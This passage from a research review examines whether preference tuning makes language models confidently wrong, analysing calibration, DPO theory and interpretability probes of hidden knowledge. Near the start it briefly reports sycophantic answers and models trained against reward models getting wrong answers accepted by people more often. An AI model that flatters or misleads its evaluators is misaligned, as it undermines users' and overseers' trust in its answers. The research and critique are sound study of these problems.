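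The judge in both comparisons had access to the truth, which real raters seldom have, but easier changes can also help. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the dialogue that the reward model scored, and this alone made it choose fewer sycophantic answers. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked a text for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked almost every kind of error more closely. They suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be careful.

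But giving raters tools and time doesn't guarantee a better training signal. The crowdworkers who missed so many factual errors could search the web. Wen's judges could read the passage or run the program, and they earned more for a correct verdict. Of the two reward models for the reading task, one was trained on judgments made without a time limit and the other on casual votes from Chatbot Arena. After a language model was trained against either one, the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points.

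## The same models before and after tuning

The most direct test of the claim is to ask a model the same questions before and after tuning. This comparison covers models that people use, but it isolates the effect of tuning less well than the controlled experiments do, because developers change many things between the two versions and a base model often needs a different prompt to answer at all.

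### InstructGPT and GPT-4

One of the first such comparisons found less hallucination after tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, first with SFT on about 13,000 prompts and then with RLHF. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the supplied text, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

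This is good evidence that tuning can reduce hallucination, but we can learn little from it about capability mismatch, because the prompt already contained all the facts the model needed. The improvement may come largely from following the instruction, which GPT-3 often failed to do. The comparison also combines both stages of tuning, so we can't tell whether RLHF reduced hallucination any further after SFT.

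The gain was smaller when the models had to answer from memory. Ouyang and colleagues report a small but significant improvement on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give that reply, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood.

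Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through the examples in the SFT stage, although the loss on held-out examples got worse after the first. They kept going because the extra passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. A rising held-out loss can be a sign of overconfidence, so the extra passes may also have made the model overconfident.

OpenAI examined calibration in its GPT-4 report. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites that report for the finding that RLHF harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also read the reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading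 commercial systems.

Some kinds of overconfidence are easy to undo. A model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. If there are only two candidates and their logits differ by 3, the leading one gets a probability of 95%. At $T = 2$ it gets 82%. If tuning had simply doubled every gap between logits, a temperature of 2 would restore the original probabilities exactly. But if tuning widened the gaps behind wrong answers more than those behind right ones, no single temperature could repair the damage. A rise in ECE after tuning therefore matters most if confidence has also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

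### From repetition to invention

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied what models do when they run out of facts. They wrote 95 prompts that asked for more facts than exist, such as a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings. They marked each item on a model's list as correct, a repeat of an earlier item, or a hallucination if it was new and false.

On average, tuned models repeated themselves less than their base versions and hallucinated more. The shift was larger in OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 than in Dolly, a more lightly tuned version of the Pythia models. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception because, after tuning, it often stopped early or changed the subject. It therefore made fewer factual claims, both true and false, but the share that were false still rose slightly.

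A base model that writes "blue" twenty times and a tuned model that adds purple and orange have both run out of facts, but only the tuned model is hallucinating. In this sense, tuning created false statements by replacing one kind of failure with another. The new failure is worse for users because false items are harder to spot than repeated ones.

The same shift from repetition to invention also occurred in base models as they grew larger or trained for longer. When Ivgi and colleagues asked for facts about invented people, Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters hallucinated about 15% of their answers, and larger ones more than 30%. More random sampling had the same effect. The shift seems to accompany most changes that make a model's text more fluent or varied, so it is weak evidence that tuning to human preferences in particular causes hallucination.

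Ivgi and colleagues also tried to make the models stop. They cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found signs that language models, especially large ones, can judge what they don't know. But when Ivgi's team told tuned models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all of them hallucinated more. The base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did better after seeing three examples of short lists, each followed by a change of topic. They often changed the topic themselves when they ran out of answers. These results don't fairly compare base and tuned models, because the base models received examples and the tuned models received an instruction.

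### Five pairs of models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, a much larger comparison, Huang and colleagues asked five base models and their tuned versions 22,267 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. PopQA includes many obscure people and places. A confident error is again a wrong answer with an average token probability of at least 0.95.

The table shows each model before and after tuning. The second and third columns of figures follow from the counts that Huang and colleagues published:

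| Model | Confident errors | All errors | Share of confident answers that were right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 10,622 → 12,971 | 96% → 75% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 12,036 → 13,761 | 97% → 74% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 9,947 → 12,090 | 97% → 89% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 9,423 → 11,652 | 97% → 89% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
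| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 10,668 → 12,512 | 96% → 77% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors rose 10-fold to 35-fold, while total errors rose by only 14% to 24%. In Mistral-7B, total errors rose by 22% and confident errors rose 14-fold. If confident errors had also risen by 22%, there would have been about 118 of them instead of 1,366. On these figures, tuning changed the model's certainty far more than how often it was wrong.

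The multiples make the change look more alarming than it is, because the starting numbers were very small. Even after tuning, about nine in ten of Mistral-7B's errors had a confidence below 0.95. The number of right answers above that threshold also rose, from 2,378 to 4,133. But someone who trusted only the answers above the threshold would have been wrong about one time in 25 with the base model and about one time in four with the tuned one.

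The tuned Qwen3-8B, for example, named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.987. The capital is Regina, though Saskatoon is larger. In PopQA, confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get 10 to 10,000 views a month. This fits the idea that hallucinations are concentrated beyond the limits of what a model knows.

### Problems with the counts

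Huang and colleagues also published separate results for PopQA and TriviaQA. For the four models that appear in both places, these results disagree with the main comparison about whether tuning made the models less accurate. The table combines the separate results, weighting each collection by its number of questions:

| Model | Accuracy, main comparison | Accuracy, separate results | Confident errors, main comparison | Confident errors, separate results |
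|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 35.8% → 47.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 63 → 1,630 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 41.2% → 51.4% | 50 → 1,768 | 92 → 924 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 39.3% → 51.3% | 38 → 596 | 23 → 672 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 47.1% → 56.9% | 104 → 2,061 | 113 → 1,130 |

Tuning lowers accuracy by about 8 to 11 points in one set of the paper's figures and raises it by about 10 to 12 in the other. The two sets can't both describe the same runs, and the conflict could come from differences in the prompts or in how a program extracted the answers. The paper is therefore poor evidence that tuning makes models wrong more often. In the separate results, Mistral-7B's total errors fall from 14,305 to 11,662 after tuning.

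Confident errors rise steeply in both sets, so that finding is more reliable, but the size of the rise varies. For Qwen3-8B, it is 35-fold in one set and 10-fold in the other. The base models made so few confident errors that small differences in procedure greatly change the multiple. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has 38 confident errors in the main comparison, 23 in the separate results, and 63 in a third table that follows the stages of training.

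The scoring is another possible source of error. A program marked an answer right if it contained one of the accepted names for the correct person, place or thing. If tuned models phrase their answers differently from base models, the program may mark more of their correct answers wrong, which could explain part of the apparent drop in accuracy. This can't explain most of the confident errors, because two trained annotators checked a random sample of 500 of them and judged 493 to be real falsehoods. The annotators did not check the less confident errors, which are much more common.

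The way one asks the question matters too. A tuned model normally receives a question inside a chat format, with special markers around the user's turn. To see whether this format causes the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues also gave tuned models a bare prompt with only the question and a space for the answer:

| Model | Base model | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
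| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Their counts of confident errors don't support their conclusion that the change in the model's weights accounts for most of the effect. With the chat format, the tuned Mistral-7B made 1,567 more confident errors than the base model. With the bare prompt, about half of these extra errors (801) remained, compared with about a third for Qwen3-8B and about 15% for Llama 3 8B. The format therefore accounts for about half of the extra errors in Mistral-7B and most of them in the other two models. The weights clearly matter too, since even with the bare prompt, confident errors were 4 to 14 times as common in the tuned models as in the base models.

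The control is also imperfect. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base models' prompt, but the latter also contained two solved examples and an instruction to give only a name. Without these, a tuned model may answer in a full sentence, whose ordinary words lower the average token probability, so the bare prompt could hide some confident errors.

### Which stage adds the certainty

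A comparison of only the first and last versions can't tell us which kind of training made the difference. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model based on Llama 3.1 8B, published a checkpoint after each stage. Its last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Huang and colleagues tested every checkpoint:

| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident right answers, share of questions | First-token entropy |
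|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 24.6% | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability across tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and higher when many tokens share it. The answers were about three tokens long at all four checkpoints, so a change in length can't explain the results.

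SFT increased confident errors four-fold, DPO then more than doubled them, and reinforcement learning added another 37%. DPO added 363 of the 789 extra errors, or 46%. The rest came from stages that didn't use human preferences, unless we count the choice of answers for SFT. This doesn't fit well with the view that confident hallucination results from what people like to hear. Raters' preference for confident answers could explain the increase from DPO, but it can't explain the similar effect of reinforcement learning, where a program checks the answers.

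A scoring rule that gives no credit for abstaining could explain it, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. Reinforcement learning's tendency to concentrate probability on outputs that were rewarded before could also explain it.

The other sequence of checkpoints is harder to interpret. Zephyr, based on Mistral-7B, made 186 confident errors before tuning, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The drop to 13 is probably due to answer length. The SFT model's wrong answers averaged 12.5 tokens, compared with 3.2 for the base model, and words such as "the" and "official" lowered their average probability. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341.

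Huang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by looking only at the first token. Zephyr's first-token entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO. But if an answer is a full sentence, the first token is often a word like "The", and low entropy there shows only that the model starts its sentences in a consistent way. The measure is more informative for Tülu 3, whose answers usually begin with the name.

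### Does DPO inflate confidence without limit?

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the DPO stage. For a single pair of answers, the DPO loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi$ the model during training. The margin $\Delta$ is therefore the amount by which training has favoured one answer over the other. The slope of the loss is

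$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

which is negative for every finite $\Delta$. Widening the margin always lowers the loss, however wide it already is. Huang and colleagues infer that if the starting model doesn't know the fact in question, training will push the first token of the preferred answer towards a probability of 1.

The formula for the slope is correct, but the inference from it is weak. The slope shrinks quickly as $\Delta$ grows. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is −0.05 when $\Delta$ is 0 and about −0.0007 when $\Delta$ is 50, so a short training run may never get near the limit. The margin can also widen without the model becoming more confident in the preferred answer. If both answers start with a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one falls to one in ten million, $\Delta$ rises to about 11.5, although the preferred answer stays at 0.01.

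The theorem also applies to the pairs in the training data, while the test questions are about other people and places. Overconfidence on those questions would have to carry over from training, which the proof doesn't address. SFT has a similar property, since its loss on a token keeps falling until the token's probability reaches 1. Huang and colleagues argue that the variety of human phrasing keeps SFT further from this limit.

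Their own training runs suggest that a short period of DPO has little effect. The tuned version of Mistral-7B made 1,615 confident errors under the prompt used for this test. After one epoch of DPO on 3,000 preference pairs, it made 1,630. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model ($\beta = 0.05$) gave 1,701, while a stronger one ($\beta = 0.2$) gave 1,595, slightly fewer than before the training. These pairs came from UltraFeedback, where AI models supplied the judgements. With the same number of pairs from Anthropic's collection of human preferences, the model made 1,718 errors, a rise of 6%. All these changes are small compared with the gap of more than a thousand errors between Mistral-7B's base and tuned versions.

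Longer training did more harm. After eight epochs the model made 2,409 confident errors, 49% more than at the start, and its accuracy had fallen by about 4 points. But Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest increase in the main comparison, showed no runaway growth in its first-token margin under DPO. It should have been one of the clearest cases if the theorem explained the difference between base and tuned models in general.

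### A ceiling on the margin

Huang and colleagues propose a repair that follows from the theorem. They replace $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with

$$\min(\beta\Delta,\, M_{\max}), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln|V|}\right),$$

where $H$ is the starting model's first-token entropy on the question and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches the ceiling, the slope is zero and the pair has no further effect on the model. The ceiling is lower when the starting model is less certain, which should protect the questions it can't answer.

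With $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, the ceiling for a completely certain starting model is 3.8. At that point, DPO already treats the preferred answer as the winner with probability $\sigma(3.8)$, or about 98%. For an entropy of 0.9, close to the average for the tuned Mistral-7B, the ceiling falls only to about 3.5. This adjustment for uncertainty is slight and seems to contribute little. In a trial on 2,000 questions, the model made 140 confident errors before any of this training, 153 after ordinary DPO, 142 after DPO with a fixed ceiling, and 138 with the default adjustable ceiling.

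The full test on Mistral-7B gave these results:

| DPO epochs | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a 35% reduction in confident errors, compares the ceiling with ordinary DPO after eight epochs. After one epoch, the reduction is 2.4%. Compared with the 1,615 errors before DPO, the ceiling reduced errors by about 3% after eight epochs and 8% after ten. ECE still worsened with the ceiling, from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten, though it worsened more under ordinary DPO. On Qwen3-8B, the ceiling made almost no difference.

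The ceiling is a sensible protection against training for too long, and it preserved accuracy with no apparent downside. But it does not bring a tuned model's calibration close to that of its base version, because most of the added certainty was already there when this training began.

### When every sample agrees

Asking a question several times would reveal a guess in the birthday example, but this seems to work less well on real tuned models. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently answered wrong. At a temperature of 0.7, about 68% of Mistral-7B's errors and 72% of Qwen3-8B's persisted, and the right answer appeared in at most 7% of samples.

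Some of this follows from how the errors were selected. If a three-token answer has an average token probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.86, so the model will usually repeat it. A more telling result comes from ranking answers by how much the samples disagreed. Chance would put right answers above wrong ones 50% of the time, and this ranking did so 78% of the time in base models but only 51% in tuned ones.

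Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found a similar loss of variety in longer answers. He drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a tuned model and grouped them by shared wording. For 40% of the questions, all ten fell into one group. When he grouped them by meaning instead, the figure was 79%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the grouping method. When all ten answers fall into one group, a detector that looks for disagreement among them gives the same score whether they are right or wrong.

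In Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with only one group was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned model. But the effect varied widely between models. In the Zephyr sequence, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and to 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes from this that DPO is the main cause, but the share was only 0.5% in Tülu 3, which also went through DPO.

Tülu 3 is also the model in which Huang and colleagues found that confident errors rose more than 13-fold. The two studies used different questions and answers of different lengths, so their results don't contradict each other. A model may become very sure of a short answer, such as a name, while still varying what it writes in a longer reply. A model that knows an answer should also give it every time. Confident errors do harm because they are repeated in the same way, so readers can no longer use repetition to tell right answers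 from wrong ones.

### Recovering the lost warning

Tuning seems to have done more than inflate every answer's confidence by a similar amount, which a higher temperature or a stricter threshold could mostly correct. The tuned Mistral-7B gave about 5,500 answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, and 74.6% of them were right. When Huang and colleagues discarded the least confident 30% of these, accuracy on the rest rose to 79.1%. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 73.8% to 82.0%. Confidence therefore still helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, but both results are well below the 96% to 97% accuracy of the base models' confident answers. Part of this gap arises because the selection was less strict for the tuned models, which still had more answers left than the base models. The rest suggests that changing the temperature would bring confidence closer to actual accuracy without making the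 errors much easier to find.

Tuning may have done less harm to the confidence that models express in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which tuned models' stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. Stated doubts matter more to ordinary users, who can't see token probabilities.

Other ways of catching confident errors without retraining also had limited success. When Huang and colleagues required each method to keep at least 97% of the right answers, methods such as taking a vote among several samples removed at most about 8% of confident errors.

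Instructing Qwen3-8B to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident removed about 75% of its confident errors, but also about 35% of its confident right answers. On Mistral-7B, the same instruction removed only 8% of the errors and 3% of the right answers. If Qwen3-8B had abstained at random, it would have lost equal shares of both. This tuned model could therefore still partly distinguish its right answers from its errors, even where its token probabilities were almost all close to 1.

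## What models know internally and what they say

If the tuned Qwen3-8B could partly distinguish its confident errors from its confident right answers, something inside the network must differ between the two. A model that hallucinates may lack the fact and have no internal sign that the fact is missing. It may instead have that sign and answer anyway, or hold the right answer and write a wrong one. Only the last two cases involve a capability-behaviour gap.

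### Ways of looking inside

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for the token. The final layer's hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token. Researchers mainly use three tools to read these states.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states to predict something about the text, such as whether the model's answer is right. If the probe predicts this correctly for new questions, the hidden states contain information about correctness.

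A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, each respond to one recognisable thing. In steering, a researcher adds more of a feature to the hidden state to see how the output changes.

The logit lens applies the model's final decoding step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. It shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

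An early study of this kind, *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024), found that the hidden states of LLaMA models differ between genuine and fabricated answers. But a model may not use a signal that researchers can decode. For example, if the hidden states record how common a name is, a probe could predict errors fairly well because models make more mistakes about obscure people, even if nothing later in the network depends on that record. To show that the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

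### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made such a change in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They first asked two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. Then they searched for features that were active on one group and not the other. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of name, so a feature active only on unknown songs would rank low.

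The best features were in the middle layers. One of them responds to Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, and to altered titles such as *20 Angry Men*. Features of this kind were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so tuning can't have created these features. Ferrando and colleagues then altered the same features in the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. The unaltered model declined to answer some of them, and it declined nearly all of them when the unknown-name feature was added. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the weights to stop the network from writing to that feature. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss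 before the change.

The steering was strong, about twice the size of the hidden state, so it is better evidence that these features can control refusal than of how much they normally do. Editing the weights is better evidence of normal use because it removes a signal instead of adding an artificially strong one. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Google had included examples of declining to answer in Gemma 2's tuning data. This tuning seems to have linked the base model's existing internal signal for unknown names to declining. The link was incomplete, since the tuned model still answered some questions about names it did not know. When Ferrando and colleagues asked it whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes".

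Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in the tuned version of the earlier Gemma 2B that predicts wrong answers before the model has written anything. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements that something is unknown, such as that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Given one right and one wrong answer, it identified the wrong one 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The percentages for probes below use this same measure, called the AUROC. The model answered every question in this test, because they had excluded those it declined.

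The features also affect recall. Some attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, retrieve facts from the position of a name. These heads attend more to known names, and adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. Dang and colleagues found that attention to names fell after tuning on facts about unknown people. Perhaps such tuning activates the unknown-name feature for familiar names, which would keep the model from retrieving facts it still stores, but neither study tested this.

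### A default that familiarity overrides

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to Anthropic's summary, they were surprised to find that Claude declines to answer by default. They describe circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and so determine whether the model answers or says it doesn't know. They also report that misfires of these circuits can cause hallucinations.

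A review of the paper gives an example of each outcome. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which switch off the default refusal. The name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to switch it off too, even if the model lacks the requested fact.

This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but has not learned the answer. A model might recognise George James Rankin from the little its training data contained about him, for example, without having learned his occupation. Hallucinations would then be most common for people and places that are only half familiar to the model, and less common for those missing from its training data. The confident errors in PopQA fit this fairly well, because they were most common for subjects that were obscure but had some readers on Wikipedia.

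A model can also be familiar with an entity and still have a wrong fact stored about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt was in Arabic. Steering worked on this wrong answer too. A signal that the model lacked an answer would not have helped here, because it had one.

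A model may also say it doesn't know something that it does know. In an experiment published on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, asking a model to play a child made an "I don't know" feature more active, although the model could normally answer the question. The feature therefore depends on both what the character would say and what the network has stored.

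A base model continues whatever text it is given, so Claude's default of declining presumably comes from tuning. If so, tuning gave Claude a mechanism for avoiding hallucination, and some of the remaining hallucinations occur when that mechanism fails. John Schulman described nearly the opposite, with tuning that teaches a network to answer whether or not it has the fact. Both could be right about different models. Gemma 2's developers trained it to decline some questions, and Claude's default suggests that Anthropic did something similar. In a model whose tuning examples never decline, the same internal sign might exist but have no connection to refusal.

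### Signs of error in the hidden states

The studies of names examine whether a model recognises a subject. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for signs that a particular answer is wrong. They tested base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on ten sets of questions, which the models could answer in their own words. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they found that the information about correctness is concentrated at "Hartford". Earlier studies had usually looked at the last token instead.

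The table shows how well different signals separated right from wrong answers to TriviaQA questions in the tuned models:

| Signal | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all tokens in the reply | 60% | 66% |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 75% | 79% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 74% | 73% |
| Probe at the end of the question | 76% | 77% |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 71% | 81% |
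| Probe at the exact answer | 85% | 83% |

The best probe beat the best signal from the model's output by 10 points in Mistral-7B and by 4 in Llama 3 8B. The probe at the end of the question is more relevant to abstention, because it works before the model starts to answer. Both models' internal states contained some information that the models were likely to fail, at a point when they could still have answered "I don't know".

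Models don't seem to have one general signal of truth. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the model's own token scores. The exceptions were mostly pairs of sets that call for similar skills, such as two collections of factual questions. Tuning a model to act on its internal signs that it doesn't know a piece of trivia might therefore do little for its answers in mathematics.

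They also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to predict the pattern from the hidden states of a single answer. Because they did this for base and tuned models, the results give some idea of what tuning does to the internal signal:

| Pattern in the 30 samples | Mistral-7B, base → tuned | Llama 3 8B, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least half the time | 88% → 82% | 86% → 81% |
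| The same wrong answer at least half the time | 59% → 67% | 59% → 64% |
| One right and one wrong answer about equally often | 63% → 68% | 61% → 65% |
| More than ten different answers | 90% → 84% | 89% → 89% |

Tuning made some patterns harder to predict and others easier, but none of the changes was large. By contrast, in the models that Huang and colleagues tested, disagreement among samples became nearly useless as a warning after tuning. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measures, but tuning may damage the outward signs of uncertainty much more than the inward ones.

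Repeated wrong answers were the hardest for the probe to identify. It had to separate them from other kinds of wrong answer as well as from right answers, so the difficulty doesn't mean that they resemble right answers inside the network.

Finally, Orgad and colleagues used their probe to choose one of the 30 answers. For the tuned Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. It made little difference where the model was already mostly right. Part of this pattern follows from how they grouped the questions, because accuracy has more room to rise where the model usually fails. The gains still show that the probe could often identify the right answer from the hidden states when the model seldom gave it. They suggest that the model's tendency to produce likely text may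 override whatever promotes the truth. That tendency comes from pretraining, so this explanation does not involve preference tuning.

### Answers that a thousand samples miss

Detecting that an answer is wrong is easier than knowing the right one. A model could be unsure about "BMW" without knowing which company is correct. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test in *Inside-Out*, which compares many possible answers to the same question.

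They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to some way of scoring answers:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

The score can come from outside the model, using its token probabilities, or from inside, using a probe. If the inside score gives a higher $K$ than every outside score they try, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

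One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
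| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. By output probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K$ is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so $K$ is 1. Gekhman and colleagues call this perfect knowledge, but the term is too strong. The probe's score estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, and every answer on the list, even "Volvo Buses", scores below 0.5, which means it is more likely to be wrong than right by the probe's estimate.

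The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because the answers are hard to guess. Three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each gave 1,000 randomly sampled answers per question, and another language model marked them. If the correct answer from the database was missing, the researchers added it. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones that the model could answer, so that it would learn to recognise right answers, not just uncertainty.

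The probe gave a higher $K$ than any outside score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best outside score's, ranging from 14% higher in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma 2 9B. The best outside score always came from showing the model an answer and asking whether it was true. In Llama, this method detected much of the knowledge that the other outside scores missed. Asking a model to check an answer instead of producing one can therefore reveal some of its "hidden" knowledge.

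For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when the correct answer also had to have an output probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

### Evidence from the last layers

*The Alignment Paradox* seems to contradict these findings. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow confident answers through the layers of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. The margin between the top two candidates for the first token stayed close to zero through the first 85% of the layers, then rose past 4 points within a few layers. A margin of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the next ($e^4 \approx 55$).

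The table shows the average layer from which the eventual first token stayed in the lead:

| Model | Layers | Confident errors | Confident right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 32 | 27.94 | 27.19 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 32 | 28.36 | 27.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 32.12 | 31.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 36 | 35.34 | 35.35 |

The late decision therefore also occurs in correct answers and in untuned models. The comparison included only answers that ended with a confidence of at least 0.95, so their final margins were bound to be wide. Tuning did change how often wrong answers ended with such high confidence.

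Huang and colleagues conclude that the network shows no early sign of a confident error and does not contain the right answer when it makes one. They cite their probes as support for the second claim, but the probes did not test it. The probes distinguished confident right answers from confident errors 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the layer and the training. This agrees with Orgad's results and is evidence against the first claim. At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, a probe already reached 74%, while the logit lens showed almost nothing before layer 27. The lens applies the last layer's decoder to every layer, so it can miss information that earlier layers hold in a different form.

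The same probes suggest that preference tuning does not remove the internal sign. At layer 31, they reached 81% before DPO and 80% after ten epochs, although confident errors had increased. The comparison is imperfect because the test set contained 2,000 confident errors, more than Mistral-7B had made before DPO, so the untuned model can't have made all of them.

### Recall and recognition

The remaining disagreement is about whether a model that makes a confident error has the right answer stored somewhere. Huang and colleagues measured how highly models ranked the first token of the right answer when they made such errors. For TriviaQA, the median rank was 6 in Mistral-7B and 5 in Qwen3-8B. For PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, it was 42 and 16. Even rank 42 is very near the top of Mistral-7B's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, although Huang and colleagues describe the right answers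 to PopQA questions as buried deep in the vocabulary. But a high rank is weak evidence that the model knows the answer, because the first token may be only a fragment, such as "B", that begins many names.

A token can also rank high yet have a tiny probability. In Mistral-7B, the right token trailed the winning one by 9.8 points on average, a gap that makes it about 18,000 times less probable. It would usually not appear in a thousand samples. Similarly, "Volvo Buses" had almost no output probability but the highest probe score.

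The difference in method explains much of the conflict. Huang and colleagues measured recall by looking at what the model was about to write. Gekhman and colleagues measured recognition by giving the model an answer and reading the resulting hidden state. A model can fail at recall but succeed at recognition, so a low rank for the right token doesn't show that the fact is missing.

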